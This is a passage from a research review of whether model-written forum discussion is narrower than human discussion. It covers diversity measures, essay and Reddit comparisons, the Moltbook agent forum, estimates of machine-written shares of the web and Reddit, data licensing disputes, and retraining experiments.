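Pooling all the answers from the five chatbots also gives an effective number of 5, but the pooled figure would be the same if each chatbot gave only one view and no two agreed. A resident who consulted a second chatbot would then hear a new view, which wouldn't happen if every chatbot offered the same five views. Researchers have to compare the pooled number with the number for each chatbot to tell the two situations apart. Hodel and West similarly point out that collapse can happen in a single model or across a set of models.

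*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) checks similarity measures against people's ratings of meaning and form, and argues that a single embedding score doesn't show which properties make two texts alike. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) argues that the right measure depends on the task. That is a good reason to measure the range of opinion by sorting comments by the view they express, and to use pairwise similarity as a supplement.

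### The embedding model, the judge and the heavy poster

*emb-diversity* (2026), a software tool, offers 22 embedding-based measures of diversity because the field has no standard one. The choice of embedding model can matter as much as the choice of measure, since it determines which aspect of the text is measured. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) found that an embedding model trained on style couldn't capture diversity of meaning, and that some results differed even between models meant to represent meaning.

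The best way to check a result is to repeat the analysis with a different measure, because a result that holds across very different methods is much more credible than one that rests on a single score. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) found that a model's repeated answers were more alike than answers from different people, then repeated the analysis with a second embedding model. The gap remained in 285 of 299 combinations of model and language. It also appeared with a measure of shared four-character sequences, which uses no embeddings.

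Using a language model as a judge brings another risk, because small errors compound. Kim and colleagues' judge decided whether two arguments substantially overlapped, and it agreed with each of two human annotators on 93% of the pairs they checked. Suppose, at worst, that the other 7% were all false matches. In a group of five, each argument is compared with four others, so the judge would miss about a quarter of the unique arguments (1 − 0.93⁴ ≈ 0.25). Human and model text could still be roughly compared if the judge made equal errors on both. But Wu and Bodhwani warn that judges especially need checking on perspectives unfamiliar to them, and those are likely to be the rare human ones.

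Poole-Dayan and colleagues identified views without a machine judge, by having participants vote on each other's statements and grouping people who voted alike. They also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro as a substitute for human raters of the models' answers, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.88 with people's. That supports using Gemini to rank models, but it's weaker evidence that Gemini would detect when a particular view is missing.

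Heavy posters can make a varied community look uniform. Suppose 41 residents write 100 comments about the Mill Street closure. One resident writes 60 of them, all opposed, and the other 40 write one each, split evenly among five views, one of which is opposition. The split is 68/8/8/8/8 by comment and 9/8/8/8/8 by person, which gives an effective number of views of 2.9 and 5.0 respectively. The count by comment describes what a model trained on the forum would learn from, while the count by person describes what the residents who posted think, so a study needs to state which it is measuring.

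Surveys avoid the problem by taking one answer per person. Researchers who study forums can count each author once, though this fails if one person runs many accounts. To remove automated messages from their chat data, Qiu and colleagues dropped 97,809 conversations that shared their first 75 characters with more than 75 others. Most of the dropped conversations came from software using the chat site as a free service. They also followed the most active users individually, to check that changes in the overall figures weren't just due to a change in who was using the site.

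## Whether model-written discussion is narrower than human discussion

Researchers can test this most directly by putting the same question to people and to models and comparing what they write. Since late 2025, they have done so with newspaper debates, Reddit threads, lists of trees and vegetables, and a forum where AI agents write the posts. Nearly all found the models' text narrower, but the size of the gap depends heavily on what they counted and which people they compared the models with.

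### One argument from five models

In the former New York Times feature Room for Debate, invited writers each answered a contested question in a short essay. Kim and colleagues collected 1,039 of these essays from 195 debates and had five models, from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and MiniMax families, answer the same questions. Among the human writers, 65.3% of main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% among the models.

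One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models wrote that people should keep up the hygiene that prevents disease but stop anxiously pursuing sterility. Two of the nine human writers argued much the same. Others wrote that standards of hygiene differ between cultures, that advertisers keep the obsession going, or that purification rituals are really a search for the sacred.

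The 3.4% figure makes the models look more uniform than they are. Each model wrote as many essays on a question as there were human writers, but Kim and colleagues then chose one representative argument per model, which removed any variety within a model. The same procedure could make people look uniform. Suppose five towns each split 40/25/20/10/5 among the same five views on closing a street, and the same view is the most common in every town. Choosing one representative argument per town would give a unique rate of zero, even though each town has as much variety as if it had about four equally common views. The figure does show that models from five companies usually have the same most common argument. On a forum where hundreds of people each ask a chatbot once, most of them will get that argument.

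The human figure is probably high because editors invited the writers, and an editor has little use for two essays that make the same point. Ordinary forum comments would repeat each other more. The gap also appeared in 61 forums from the Boston Review, a magazine that commissions longer replies to a lead essay. The unique rates there were 78.6% for people and 18.4% for models. The gap remained large in six recent forums, some of them published after the training data of three of the five models ended, so memorised debates can't explain all of it.

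Even when people and models made the same main argument, they supported it differently. Kim and colleagues compared the supporting points in 16 debates where several people and all five models shared a main argument. Of the people's points, 41.0% were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'. People tended to name a particular case, such as Hurricane Sandy, or a particular measure, such as bicycle lanes with a physical barrier. Models more often appealed to unnamed research or a general principle. The chatbot that edited the Mill Street comment made a similar change, from the particular to the general.

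Model essays were also less likely to take a strong stance. In debates with two clear sides, 63.4% did, compared with 76.1% of human essays. Another model labelled the stances, and its labels matched a human annotator's on 70% of the 20 essays they both labelled. The proposition was supported in 56.1% of model essays and 49.7% of human essays. These two percentages combine all the debates, so they don't show whether model essays argued both sides of any one question.

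### How alike answers to the same question have to be

Kim and colleagues had human essays to compare with, but some well-known claims about sameness were made without a human comparison. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues gave dozens of models open-ended requests and treated a similarity above 0.8 between two answers as a sign of convergence. They compared this with pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which typically have a similarity of about 0.11.

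Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same request would look alike by that standard, because they share a subject, a language and a format. They examined pairs of answers that met the same request with different ideas, such as a metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Three of these researchers also worked on the papers about accumulation.

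So a similarity of 0.8 is weak evidence that two answers express the same idea. But the answers still converge somewhat. In the original study, at least 61% of pairs of answers to the same request had a similarity above 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas.

The re-examination also corrected the original study's best-known example, in which models' metaphors about time formed "just two primary clusters", one about a river and one about a weaver. Jiang's team shared answers from 43 of its models, and Schaeffer and colleagues used a language model to label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 90.2% of the answers and weaving in 3.3%. The answers therefore contained one dominant idea and many rare ones, which is hardly more varied than two clusters. But the rare ideas matter in practice, because a better prompt may draw them out. Answers about time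 were also among the least varied of those for the 12 subjects Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

A human sample might be just as repetitive. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one by paying people online to answer three of the requests, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions and left them out of the comparison.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) compares models with human data from before chatbots. Parikh asked 105 models to name one member of each of 95 categories, such as trees or tools, and also to "pick a word". Each model answered every prompt up to eight times. Because the answers were single words, Parikh could count exact matches without an embedding model or a judge. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees, and "serendipity" made up 46% of the freely chosen words.

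For 20 of the categories, earlier researchers had asked American students to list as many members as they could and recorded what they named first. The most common answer made up an average of 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories. For 14 categories, Parikh could also give each model one vote, as each student had. The models' answers were then as varied as if they had been split evenly among 2.2 options, compared with 8.9 for the students.

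In one of the exceptions, students and models were asked to name a country. 66% of the students named the United States, where they lived, while the models' answers were spread over Japan, France, Canada and others. People who share a place and a situation can give a narrower range of answers than models that don't, and this may also apply to residents of one town arguing about one street.

The census concerns word choice, and nobody has a stake in which tree they name. Small changes in the wording of a question also affected the answers. "Diamond" made up 30% of the answers when Parikh asked for a gemstone and 88% when he asked for "a precious stone". Still, the census didn't use a similarity score, so the sameness it found in the models' answers can't be a product of one.

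### Simulated Reddit threads

In *AI-human hybrid conversations*, Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026) simulated forum discussion using 120 Reddit threads from before ChatGPT. Agents running on GPT-5.2 read each original post and up to 25 of the human comments, then added 15 comments one after another. Some agents were generic, with no persona. Others had personas built from the writing styles of real Reddit users, each with an age group, a gender and five sample comments.

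The table gives the average pairwise similarity of the first 15 comments in a thread. The last column is for Moltbook, a forum for AI agents.

| Subject | People on Reddit | Generic agents | Agents with personas | Moltbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 0.253 | 0.595 | 0.447 | 0.328 |
| Gaming | 0.220 | 0.548 | 0.458 | 0.272 |
| Relationships | 0.245 | 0.560 | 0.521 | 0.334 |
| Entertainment | 0.180 | 0.463 | 0.406 | 0.312 |
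| Overall | 0.225 | 0.541 | 0.458 | 0.321 |

Giving agents personas closed about a quarter of the gap between generic agents and people. The effect was largest in technology (43%) and smallest in relationships (12%). Some of this improvement may be due to comment length. Generic agents averaged 79 words per comment, compared with 36 for agents with personas and 34 for people, and a longer comment has more room to restate what the post was about.

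Chakraborty and colleagues reran the technology threads with an 80% chance that each comment would come from a female persona. The agents wrote more about usability, job loss and caring for relatives, but their comments were as similar to one another as before.

Because the human threads started from the same posts, the objection to *Artificial Hivemind* largely doesn't apply to this study. But human threads also contain jokes, insults and digressions, which lower similarity without adding a view about the post. The agents were much less toxic than the people, and the similarity scores can't separate missing hostility from missing opinions. All the agents also ran on one model, while people on a real forum use several chatbots.

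### A forum where agents write the posts

Moltbook, which launched in January 2026, comes closest to being a forum written entirely by models. It copies Reddit's design, but its members are agents, programs that use a language model to read and post on a schedule. Anyone can register an agent, choose its model and write its instructions.

The first comparison with Reddit, Krishnan's *Moltbook vs. Reddit* (2026), used 15,051 messages from Moltbook's first days and the same number of Reddit messages of similar length from 2019. On Moltbook, 36.3% of the messages had an exact duplicate, compared with 0.29% on Reddit. The difference in vocabulary was much smaller. Word entropy was 11.44 bits on Moltbook and 12.25 bits on Reddit, which means Moltbook had the equivalent of about 57% as many equally common words.

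Ayan (2026), in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, examined 2.19 million posts from Moltbook's first two months and found that 62.8% were cryptocurrency transactions rather than discussion, mostly short lines of code that claim a quantity of some token. Agents posted these in nearly identical form and rarely got a reply. The transactions peaked on 9 February, after Krishnan had published his count, so it's unclear how many of his duplicates they explain. A later count that included them would be very weak evidence about opinion.

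Goyal, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Social Simulacra in the Wild*, asked whether Moltbook's communities had grown alike. They chose five subjects that had a community on both Moltbook and Reddit, including philosophy, trading and "off my chest", which is for confessing personal troubles. They then trained a program to guess from a text's words which community it came from. It was right 74.1% of the time on Reddit and 60.3% on Moltbook, so the agents' communities looked more alike than the human ones.

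Goyal and colleagues conclude that the Moltbook communities seemed alike largely because the same agents posted in several of them. About a third of the agents wrote in more than one of the five communities, compared with 0.5% of Reddit users. When the researchers kept only authors who stayed in one community, the program was right 80.2% of the time on Moltbook and 73.5% on Reddit.

Heavy posters are still a problem for a developer who collects the text. The most active 1% of authors wrote 47.7% of the Moltbook text in the study, compared with 13.5% of the Reddit text.

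Individual agents were easier to tell apart than individual people. With ten texts from each of 50 authors, a program identified the right author 80.0% of the time on Moltbook and 30.4% on Reddit. An agent that keeps reusing a template is easy to identify, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily indicate variety. Neither test measures the range of views within a discussion. The similarity scores in the table come closer to doing so, and they place Moltbook between the agents with personas and the people. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that Moltbook's mixture of models helps. But the Moltbook and Reddit threads didn't start from the same posts, so their topics may explain some of the difference.

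Moltbook comments also contained 47% fewer hedging words than Reddit comments, which is hard to reconcile with the weak stances in Kim and colleagues' essays. One possible reason is that owners tell their agents what to think. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the configuration files where owners set their agents' beliefs, personality and posting rules, and reports that people bypassed the site's checks on agents to run spam campaigns.

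Researchers disagree about how much of the activity on Moltbook is autonomous. Li, in *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), found that the posts that made the site famous, such as claims of consciousness and manifestos against humanity, came overwhelmingly from agents that showed strong signs of direct human prompting. Goyal and colleagues cite Li's work as showing that only a minority of active agents were truly autonomous. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) uses posting patterns and profile disclosures to estimate that people steered only 15–20% of active posters. Moltbook doesn't verify autonomy, so outsiders can't settle the question.

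The text is model-written either way, but the doubt affects what we can infer from Moltbook about other forums. Its variety may come partly from the different instructions that thousands of people wrote, and its duplicates partly from people who wanted to spam. Residents who paste a question about Mill Street into a chatbot give it much less direction than an owner who writes a page of beliefs for an agent, so the generic agents in the simulation may be a better guide to what those residents would post.

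### Facts compared with a web search

Wright and colleagues studied factual claims instead of arguments, and their results are the most encouraging. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, using 200 differently worded prompts per topic, and extracted about 70 million claims from the answers. For comparison, they extracted claims from up to 40 of Google's top results for each topic.

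Every model's answers were less varied than the web pages. GPT-5 came closest, with an average effective number of 2,621 distinct claims per topic. The web pages had 3,110, or 18.7% more. The true gap is probably larger, because the sample of web pages captured a smaller share of its full range of claims than the samples of model answers did.

But newer models were generally more varied than older ones from the same family. Qwen was the exception, while Gemma 3 and GPT-5 showed the largest gains over their predecessors. This is evidence against the simple prediction that models get steadily narrower as the web fills with model-written text. It doesn't rule out harm from such text, since developers change many things between releases and the gains might have been larger without it.

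Parikh's results over successive releases are less encouraging. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more likely to give the same answers as other models. Some recent Claude models became less likely to, and there was no clear trend once he separated small models from large ones. Both studies can be right, because a newer model may produce more facts than its predecessor over 200 prompts while answering a simple question more conventionally the first time, and that first answer is the one most people see when they ask about something like a street closure.

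Models that could consult search results produced a range of claims about 70% wider than models working from memory. Wright and colleagues warn that this benefit could disappear if models write most of the pages that a search finds. Surprisingly, smaller models were more varied than larger ones, but some of that variety may come from false claims, which raise the diversity score as much as true ones.

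The overall score also doesn't show whose knowledge the models' claims reflect. For topics tied to particular countries, the researchers compared the models' English claims with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The claims reflected the English articles significantly better for five of the eight countries, and reflected the local-language articles better for none.

### Asking for more variety

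Some of these gaps shrink when someone asks the models for variety. Kim and colleagues told each model to write a set of essays that differed as widely as possible in their claims, reasons and structure. The share of unique main arguments then ranged from 45% for GPT to 82% for Gemini. Each model covered between 50% and 55% of the human writers' arguments, and all five together covered 73.9%.

The models' coverage of half the arguments should again be judged against what a second group of people would cover. In a group of five, a human writer's argument had no match among the other four about 65% of the time. If a second panel of five differed from the first as much as the first panel's members differed from each other, it would cover only about 40% of the first panel's arguments. A real second panel might do better than that, because editors choose writers to differ within a panel. Without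 a comparison to a real second panel, the models' coverage isn't good evidence that models told to vary are narrower than people.

The evidence on supporting points is stronger. With the same instruction, only 22.9% of the models' supporting points were unique, little more than half the human rate. Kim and colleagues also gave the models the main argument, biography and tone of particular human writers. Even then, when a single model wrote for different people in turn, only 18.4% of its points were unique on average. The share of strong stances rose only slightly, from 63.4% to 66.4%, but the models now supported and opposed propositions about as often as people did.

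Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of a request for a metaphor, including one telling the model that it was a poet known for startling images. The answers spread out more in wording than in ideas. Measures of variety based on embeddings rose sharply, and one more than tripled. Under the most effective rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 34% of the answers that a judge could classify. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance.

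Models asked for something unusual can still give mostly the same few answers. When Parikh asked 44 models for "an unusual fruit", durian made up 44% of the answers and rambutan 34%. Models that avoided the obvious answer without being asked to also tended to agree on the next one. Of the answers that named a condiment other than ketchup, 91% were mustard.

This limits what someone gains by consulting several chatbots, but doing so still turns up more arguments. Kim and colleagues' five models together found 98.1% of the arguments that more than one human writer had made, and 67.8% of those that only one writer had made. Specialised models may also add something, since they helped to preserve a broader range of views in Peter and colleagues' study of proposed solutions to climate change.

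A resident who asks several chatbots for as many different views as possible will therefore probably get every common argument about Mill Street. They are less likely to get the market-day proposal or reasons that depend on knowing a particular shop. Few people ask for this variety, and when they don't, the posts a forum gets are closer to the generic agents' threads.

Developers could train models to offer rare arguments more readily, but the tools they use to score answers may discourage it. Kim and colleagues tested six automatic evaluators, including two reward models, which learn from people's preferences to predict which answers people will like. All six favoured essays with a shared argument over essays with a unique one. Among human essays, they did so in 59% to 75% of debates, although the lowest of these results could have been due to chance. When a person and a model made the same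 argument, five of the six favoured the model's essay at least 89% of the time. Common arguments may well be better on average, and Kim and colleagues didn't judge whether the unique ones were good. But a developer who relied on these evaluators would tend to train a model to offer the market-day proposal less often, whether or not it was a good idea.

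## How much model-written discussion reaches training sets

Narrow comments can make a later model narrower only if a developer trains it on them, and the effect depends on their share of the training text. The leading AI companies don't publish that figure. Researchers have estimated how much of the public web and of Reddit is written by models, but working out the share in a training set from those estimates takes several more steps.

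### A quarter of web pages

The best estimate for the web comes from Visokay and colleagues, who found model-generated or model-edited text on about 24% of pages in August 2026. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots going back to January 2019. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

The share also varies across the web. It was 11.6% on the most linked-to sites, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% on the least linked-to, which mostly belong to small businesses, local organisations and individuals. It was 32.8% on pages entirely in English and 17.0% on pages with no English.

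Visokay and colleagues couldn't simply count the pages that a detector flagged, because detectors flag some human pages and miss some machine-written ones. Suppose a detector flags a share *f* of all pages, wrongly flags a share *u* of the human ones and catches a share *s* of the machine-written ones. The true share of machine-written pages is then

*(f − u) / (s − u)*

Their own statistical model is more elaborate and estimates these quantities together for different kinds of page, but the principle is the same.

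To find *u*, they ran their main detector, an open model from Pangram, on pages that Common Crawl collected before 2022, when hardly anyone published machine-written text. It flagged 4.5% of the English pages and 28.5% of the pages that mixed English with another language. Nearly all of those flags must have been mistakes. When they checked 20,100 of the old pages with a stronger commercial detector, it flagged only two.

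They measured *s* on text known to come from models. The open detector caught about 72.5% of the English examples. If it flagged 26.8% of English pages today, for example, the formula would give a true share of (0.268 − 0.045)/(0.725 − 0.045), or about 33%.

The estimate's weak point is *s*, the share of machine-written text that the detector catches. It ranged from 66% to 100% across the English collections. With 26.8% of pages flagged, the true share would be 36% at the lower rate and 23% at the higher one. In other languages the detector caught only 36% of machine-written text, so each correctly flagged page represents nearly three machine-written pages. Visokay and colleagues also ran a second detector, Binoculars, on pages with English text, but in their fitted model it was hardly better than chance. The estimate therefore rests mostly on one detector, and its stated range of 22.9% to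 24.4% is probably too narrow.

In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) got much better results from Binoculars by judging whole sites. They discarded pages with too little continuous prose, then combined the scores of 15 pages from each site. In tests, this method wrongly flagged about 0.12% of human-written sites. He and Govindan found that 20.9% of the English-language sites they sampled from 2026 crawls consisted mostly of machine-written text, up from 2.0% in late 2022. They call this a lower bound because Binoculars misses text from the newest models.

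Other estimates are higher, mainly because they count different things. The last two rows of this table come from earlier studies that Visokay and colleagues review.

| Text counted | Date | Machine-written share |
|---|---|---|
| All web pages, generated or edited | August 2026 | 24% |
| English-only web pages, generated or edited | August 2026 | 33% |
| English sites, mostly generated | January–July 2026 | At least 21% |
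| Newly archived English pages, generated or assisted | Mid-2025 | About 35% |
| Newly published English articles, mainly generated | Early 2026 | Nearly half |

Machine-written text makes up a larger share of new pages than of the web as a whole, because a crawl in 2026 still picks up pages that people wrote in 2015. A developer who trains only on the latest pages would have a much higher proportion of machine-written text in the training set than one who trains on everything.

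### What researchers know about Reddit

None of these figures measures model-written discussion specifically. Visokay and colleagues say theirs doesn't apply to social platforms, many of which block Common Crawl's crawler. They also left out pages with fewer than 500 characters and scored each comment thread as a single document, so one model-edited comment among forty human ones would probably go unnoticed.

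The most detailed study of comments is still by La Cava and colleagues, and it covers 2022 to 2024. Machine-written comments were most common in r/teenagers, where they reached 8.46% in February 2023. They peaked in July 2023 at 7.69% in r/malefashionadvice and 6.33% in r/askscience. Communities for debate, such as r/changemyview and r/politics, had the lowest shares. La Cava and colleagues suggest that people go there to express their own views and have little reason to let a chatbot do it. If so, the forums that matter most for the range of opinion were also the least affected.

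These numbers are rough, though. La Cava and colleagues counted a comment as machine-written only if the detector was at least 99% confident, and lowering that threshold to 95% doubled their estimate. Unlike Visokay and colleagues, they didn't correct for the detector's errors, which matter more when the true share is small. A detector that wrongly flagged one human comment in 200 would give an estimate of 0.5% for a community with no machine-written comments. The result for r/teenagers looks doubtful for this reason. The detector flagged comments posted there before ChatGPT came out, many of which were repetitive and had no punctuation. La Cava and colleagues attribute these comments to older text generators, but teenagers may have written some of them.

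Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, avoided labelling individual comments. They compared communities where people ask for practical information, such as r/legaladvice and r/personalfinance, with 90 hobby communities, such as r/knitting. Their method had three steps:

1. They calculated each community's average detector score in 2021–22 and again in 2024–25.
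2. They subtracted the change in the hobby communities from the change in the informational ones. If the detector is always too harsh on certain writers, this cancels out.
3. They divided the result by the gap in score between human text and text they had generated with known models, which converts it into a share of posts or comments.

For posts, the difference in step 2 was 0.053 points. Posts generated by GPT-4o scored 2.48 points higher than human ones, so the machine-written share had risen about 2 percentage points more (0.053/2.48) in the informational communities than in the hobby ones. Using other models' posts for the comparison gave about 3 percentage points. Comments showed no extra rise, with an estimate of −0.5 percentage points using Binoculars and GPT-4o (margin of error from −3.0 to +2.2).

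This is fairly good evidence that chatbot answers haven't flooded advice forums in particular. It doesn't establish the total share of machine-written comments, because the method would have shown no difference if that share had risen by ten points in both groups. Neither detector could also reliably distinguish human comments from those generated with DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5.2, two of the four models that Ibrahim and Zaki tried.

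Their count of posts is more reassuring, since it needs no detector. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, posting in the informational communities didn't fall by more than 3.4% relative to the hobby ones, and by 2024–25 it had risen. Reddit was still producing plenty of new discussion, most of it apparently human, although some researchers had feared that people would stop asking each other questions once chatbots could answer them.

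### Why the web and forum figures are so far apart

Only part of the gap between 24% for the web and 1.28% for r/politics is real, so the figures don't show that forums contain almost no model-written text. A business can fill a site with generated articles to attract visitors from search engines, and He and Govindan found that mostly machine-written sites were more likely than others to sell something. Someone arguing on a forum gains nothing from producing a thousand comments, unless the aim is marketing or a campaign.

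Much of the gap between the Reddit and web estimates comes from differences in dates and definitions. The Reddit data end in December 2024, when the growth rates from Visokay and colleagues imply a web share of about 11%. Their figure also includes edited pages and a correction for missed text, while the Reddit figure includes only near-certain cases. La Cava and colleagues cite another study that used a different detector and classed about 2.5% of Reddit posts from 2022 to mid-2024 as AI-generated. A few per cent is a reasonable guess for Reddit at that time, and there is no good estimate for late 2026.

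Short comments are a further problem. La Cava and colleagues required at least 250 tokens, which left 9 million of the 38 million comments they had collected. Ibrahim and Zaki required at least 200 characters. The edited comment about Mill Street has about 145 characters, so both studies would have excluded it, along with most quick replies.

Editing by models makes model-written text even harder to count. The resident decided what to oppose, but the chatbot wrote nearly all the words. Visokay and colleagues would want to count a page like that as machine-written, but He and Govindan would not, and they designed their method to ignore such pages. When they had models rewrite the pages of 328 human-written sites, the method classed no more than three of the sites as machine-written. Detectors also disagree. On a set of texts that people had written with a model, the open Pangram detector flagged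 94.2% and Binoculars flagged 34.1%.

Which of these is right depends on the purpose of the count, so no detector can settle it. Studying the range of opinion requires knowing whether the chatbot changed the view. The amount of editing doesn't show this, because a light edit may remove a comment's most unusual point while a heavy one may keep it. Detectors also can't identify a chatbot's opinion that a person has read and retyped in their own words.

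### Crawls, licences and lawsuits

Open crawls are the easiest route into training, but they miss forums that block crawlers or require a login, which makes licences for their content valuable. Reddit's deal with Google is worth about $60 million a year, according to Insider Monkey's *Reddit (RDDT) May Walk Away From Google's (GOOGL) $60 Million-a-Year Deal*. In July 2026, International Business Times' *Reddit Is Reportedly Not Renewing an AI Deal With Google* relayed reports that Reddit would not extend the deal, while Insider Monkey wrote only that Reddit might walk away.

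Reddit then reported quarterly results without announcing any new licensing deals, and its shares fell 21%, according to The Straits Times. The company can probably afford to hold out. Advertising brought in $762 million of its $805 million in revenue that quarter, according to EMARKETER's *Reddit posts 64% ad revenue jump, but Google dispute clouds outlook*, so licences accounted for at most about 5%. Even if the Google deal ends, models already trained on Reddit's posts will still reflect them.

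Reddit is also suing companies that it accuses of taking posts without a licence. In one case, it alleges that Anthropic used bots to copy posts and trained its chatbot, Claude, on them. A federal judge sent that case back to a California state court in March 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*). Reddit's claims rest on its user agreement and on state business law. Fair use has helped AI companies in copyright disputes over books, but it isn't a defence to breach of contract. The order decided only which court will hear the case, and Reddit still has to prove its allegations.

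In the other case, Reddit alleges that SerpApi, a company that collects search results, scraped Reddit posts indirectly, from Google's results pages. According to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*, Reddit says the posts were meant for sale to the AI search company Perplexity, for use in training. A federal judge in Manhattan has let most of the suit go ahead, as MediaPost's *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi* (2026) reported in August. Masnick (2026), in *Judge Rejects Google’s Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*, thinks the suit is misconceived because users own the copyright in their posts. He also notes that another judge dismissed a similar suit by Google, though Google may refile it.

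If Reddit's allegations are true, AI companies have obtained some forum text without a public agreement, so adding up the known licences would give too low a total. Neither the licences nor the lawsuits distinguish human comments from machine-written ones, so a developer who gets the Mill Street thread gets both.

### Chats and text made to order

Developers can also train on conversations with their own chatbots, where their terms and the user's settings allow it. These conversations contain a lot of model-written text, but they can also include human writing that never reaches a forum. For example, the resident's first draft, with the hardware shop and the bag of cement, exists only in her chat. A developer who trained on users' messages but not the chatbot's replies might recover some of the variety that editing removes from public discussion.

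The largest concentrations of model-written text in training may be those developers create on purpose. Other models wrote the example answers for Olmo 3's Think models, so the synthetic share at that stage was close to 100%. Model-written forum comments are very unlikely to reach that share by accident. Developers, at least, can also easily count this text because they know where it came from.

Outsiders know much less. Open projects such as Olmo 3 release their data, and He and Govindan reused the published quality rules of Dolma, an open training set. Commercial developers sometimes give the total size of their training data, as Meta did for Llama 3, but they rarely say how much of it is forum discussion, how often the model trains on that discussion, or how much machine-written text their filters remove. Google's announcement of its Reddit deal covers what the company may do with the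 posts, but not how many it trains on.

### From a share of pages to a share of training

Developers discard most of what they collect, so even a perfect count of synthetic web pages wouldn't give the synthetic share of a training set. When He and Govindan filtered 50 million crawled pages for language, length, quality and duplication, much as a developer would, only 20.7% were left.

Filtering can lower or raise the machine-written share of a training set, depending on which pages pass. Suppose 24% of pages are machine-written and 20% of the human pages pass the filters. If 10% of the machine-written pages pass, their share falls to about 14%. If 40% pass, it rises to about 39%. Filters remove a lot of repetitive spam, but Dolma's rules also drop lines that don't end in punctuation, which favors chatbot text because chatbots punctuate better than most people on forums.

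Removing duplicates can also cut some opinions more than others. If a hundred residents paste the same slogan, "Keep Mill Street open", a developer may keep only one copy. If a hundred others ask a chatbot for a comment and get a hundred rewordings of the weekend compromise, all of them may survive. The compromise then looks far more popular than the slogan, although each had the same number of supporters. Removing duplicates from Moltbook, for instance, would take out much of the repeated text but leave posts in which agents make the same point in new words.

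Developers then decide how much weight to give each source, and may show a model some sources several times. An invented training set illustrates the effect, treating older web pages and books as entirely human:

| Source | Weight in training | Machine-written share | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages from before 2022 | 40% | 0% | 0 points |
| Web pages from a 2026 crawl | 30% | 24% | 7.2 points |
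| Books and reference works | 20% | 0% | 0 points |
| Recent forum posts | 10% | 3% | 0.3 points |

Machine-written text makes up 7.5% of the training mix, less than a third of its share of web pages, and very little of it comes from forum posts. If the developer doubled the weight of forum posts and reduced the weight of the 2026 crawl by the same amount, the machine-written share of the mix would fall to 5.4%. If 20% of forum posts were machine-written instead of 3%, that share would rise from 7.5% to 9.2%.

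But the average for the whole set is a poor estimate for a new dispute like the Mill Street closure, which only the recent web pages and forum posts could cover. These make up 40% of the original mix and contain all of its machine-written text, which is 7.5% of the total. If discussion of the closure has the same proportions, about 19% of the training text on the subject is machine-written. The share could be much higher if a few residents use chatbots heavily, or zero if nobody uses them.

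## What happens when models are retrained on social text

Researchers study how model-written posts affect later models by running small experiments in which they train models on posts that earlier models wrote. The most useful of these experiments for understanding the range of opinion is by Kovač and colleagues, who used posts from Twitter and Reddit and tracked the posts' political lean. They measured variety much as an earlier study of Reddit stories had.

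### Stories from Reddit

In *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (2023), Guo, Shang and colleagues studied linguistic variety at a time when most work on retraining focused on how well models performed. They fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small model from Meta, on 272,600 stories that people had written for a Reddit writing forum. Each later model trained only on its predecessor's stories, for six rounds in all. The table gives three of their measures, each on a scale from 0 to 100.

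| Measure | People | First model | Sixth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different three-word sequences, as a share of all | 70.6 | 44.2 | 38.6 |
| Variety of sentence structure | 4.84 | 4.23 | 1.96 |
| Variety of meaning | 43.7 | 41.4 | 42.5 |

Most of the loss of variety in wording came with the first model, which had learned only from human stories. Sentence structure kept narrowing in every round, while variety of meaning hardly changed. Guo and colleagues conclude that retraining affects the form of a text more than its content. But they measured variety of meaning by the average distance between embeddings, which off-topic text can keep high, and they noticed that the sentences within a text fitted together less and less well.

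Adding fresh human stories in each round helped only a little. Discarding the least grammatical fifth of the model's stories worsened the decline, probably because such filters tend to keep common phrasing. *Recursive Artificial Intelligence Training and the Homogenization of Discourse* (Hemesath, 2026), an undergraduate thesis, describes a similar loss of form in a model's answers to 1,000 prompts. After several rounds of retraining, the answers had gained extensive footnotes and institutional affiliations.

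### One generation of the chain

Kovač and colleagues made their chain more realistic by keeping all the old text in a pool. In each generation after the first, they trained a new base model on 4,000 posts from the pool, then added the model's posts and new human posts to it.

The researchers picked each base model at random from four small models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it with a low-compute method that trains only a small set of added parameters. They then measured how much 250 of its posts varied in meaning, and had a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, rate their quality from 0 to 100.

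They ran every chain five times with different random seeds. In a side experiment, they used up to 20 models per generation instead of one, which didn't change the overall pattern.

### How much synthetic text it takes

The first set of posts was about two million English tweets, all from before the release of GPT-3 in June 2020. At a synthetic share of 1/16, quality and variety hardly changed over 20 generations. The losses grew at 1/8 and again at 1/4, then levelled off from 1/2 upwards, so a chain with only synthetic additions did about as badly as one whose additions were half human.

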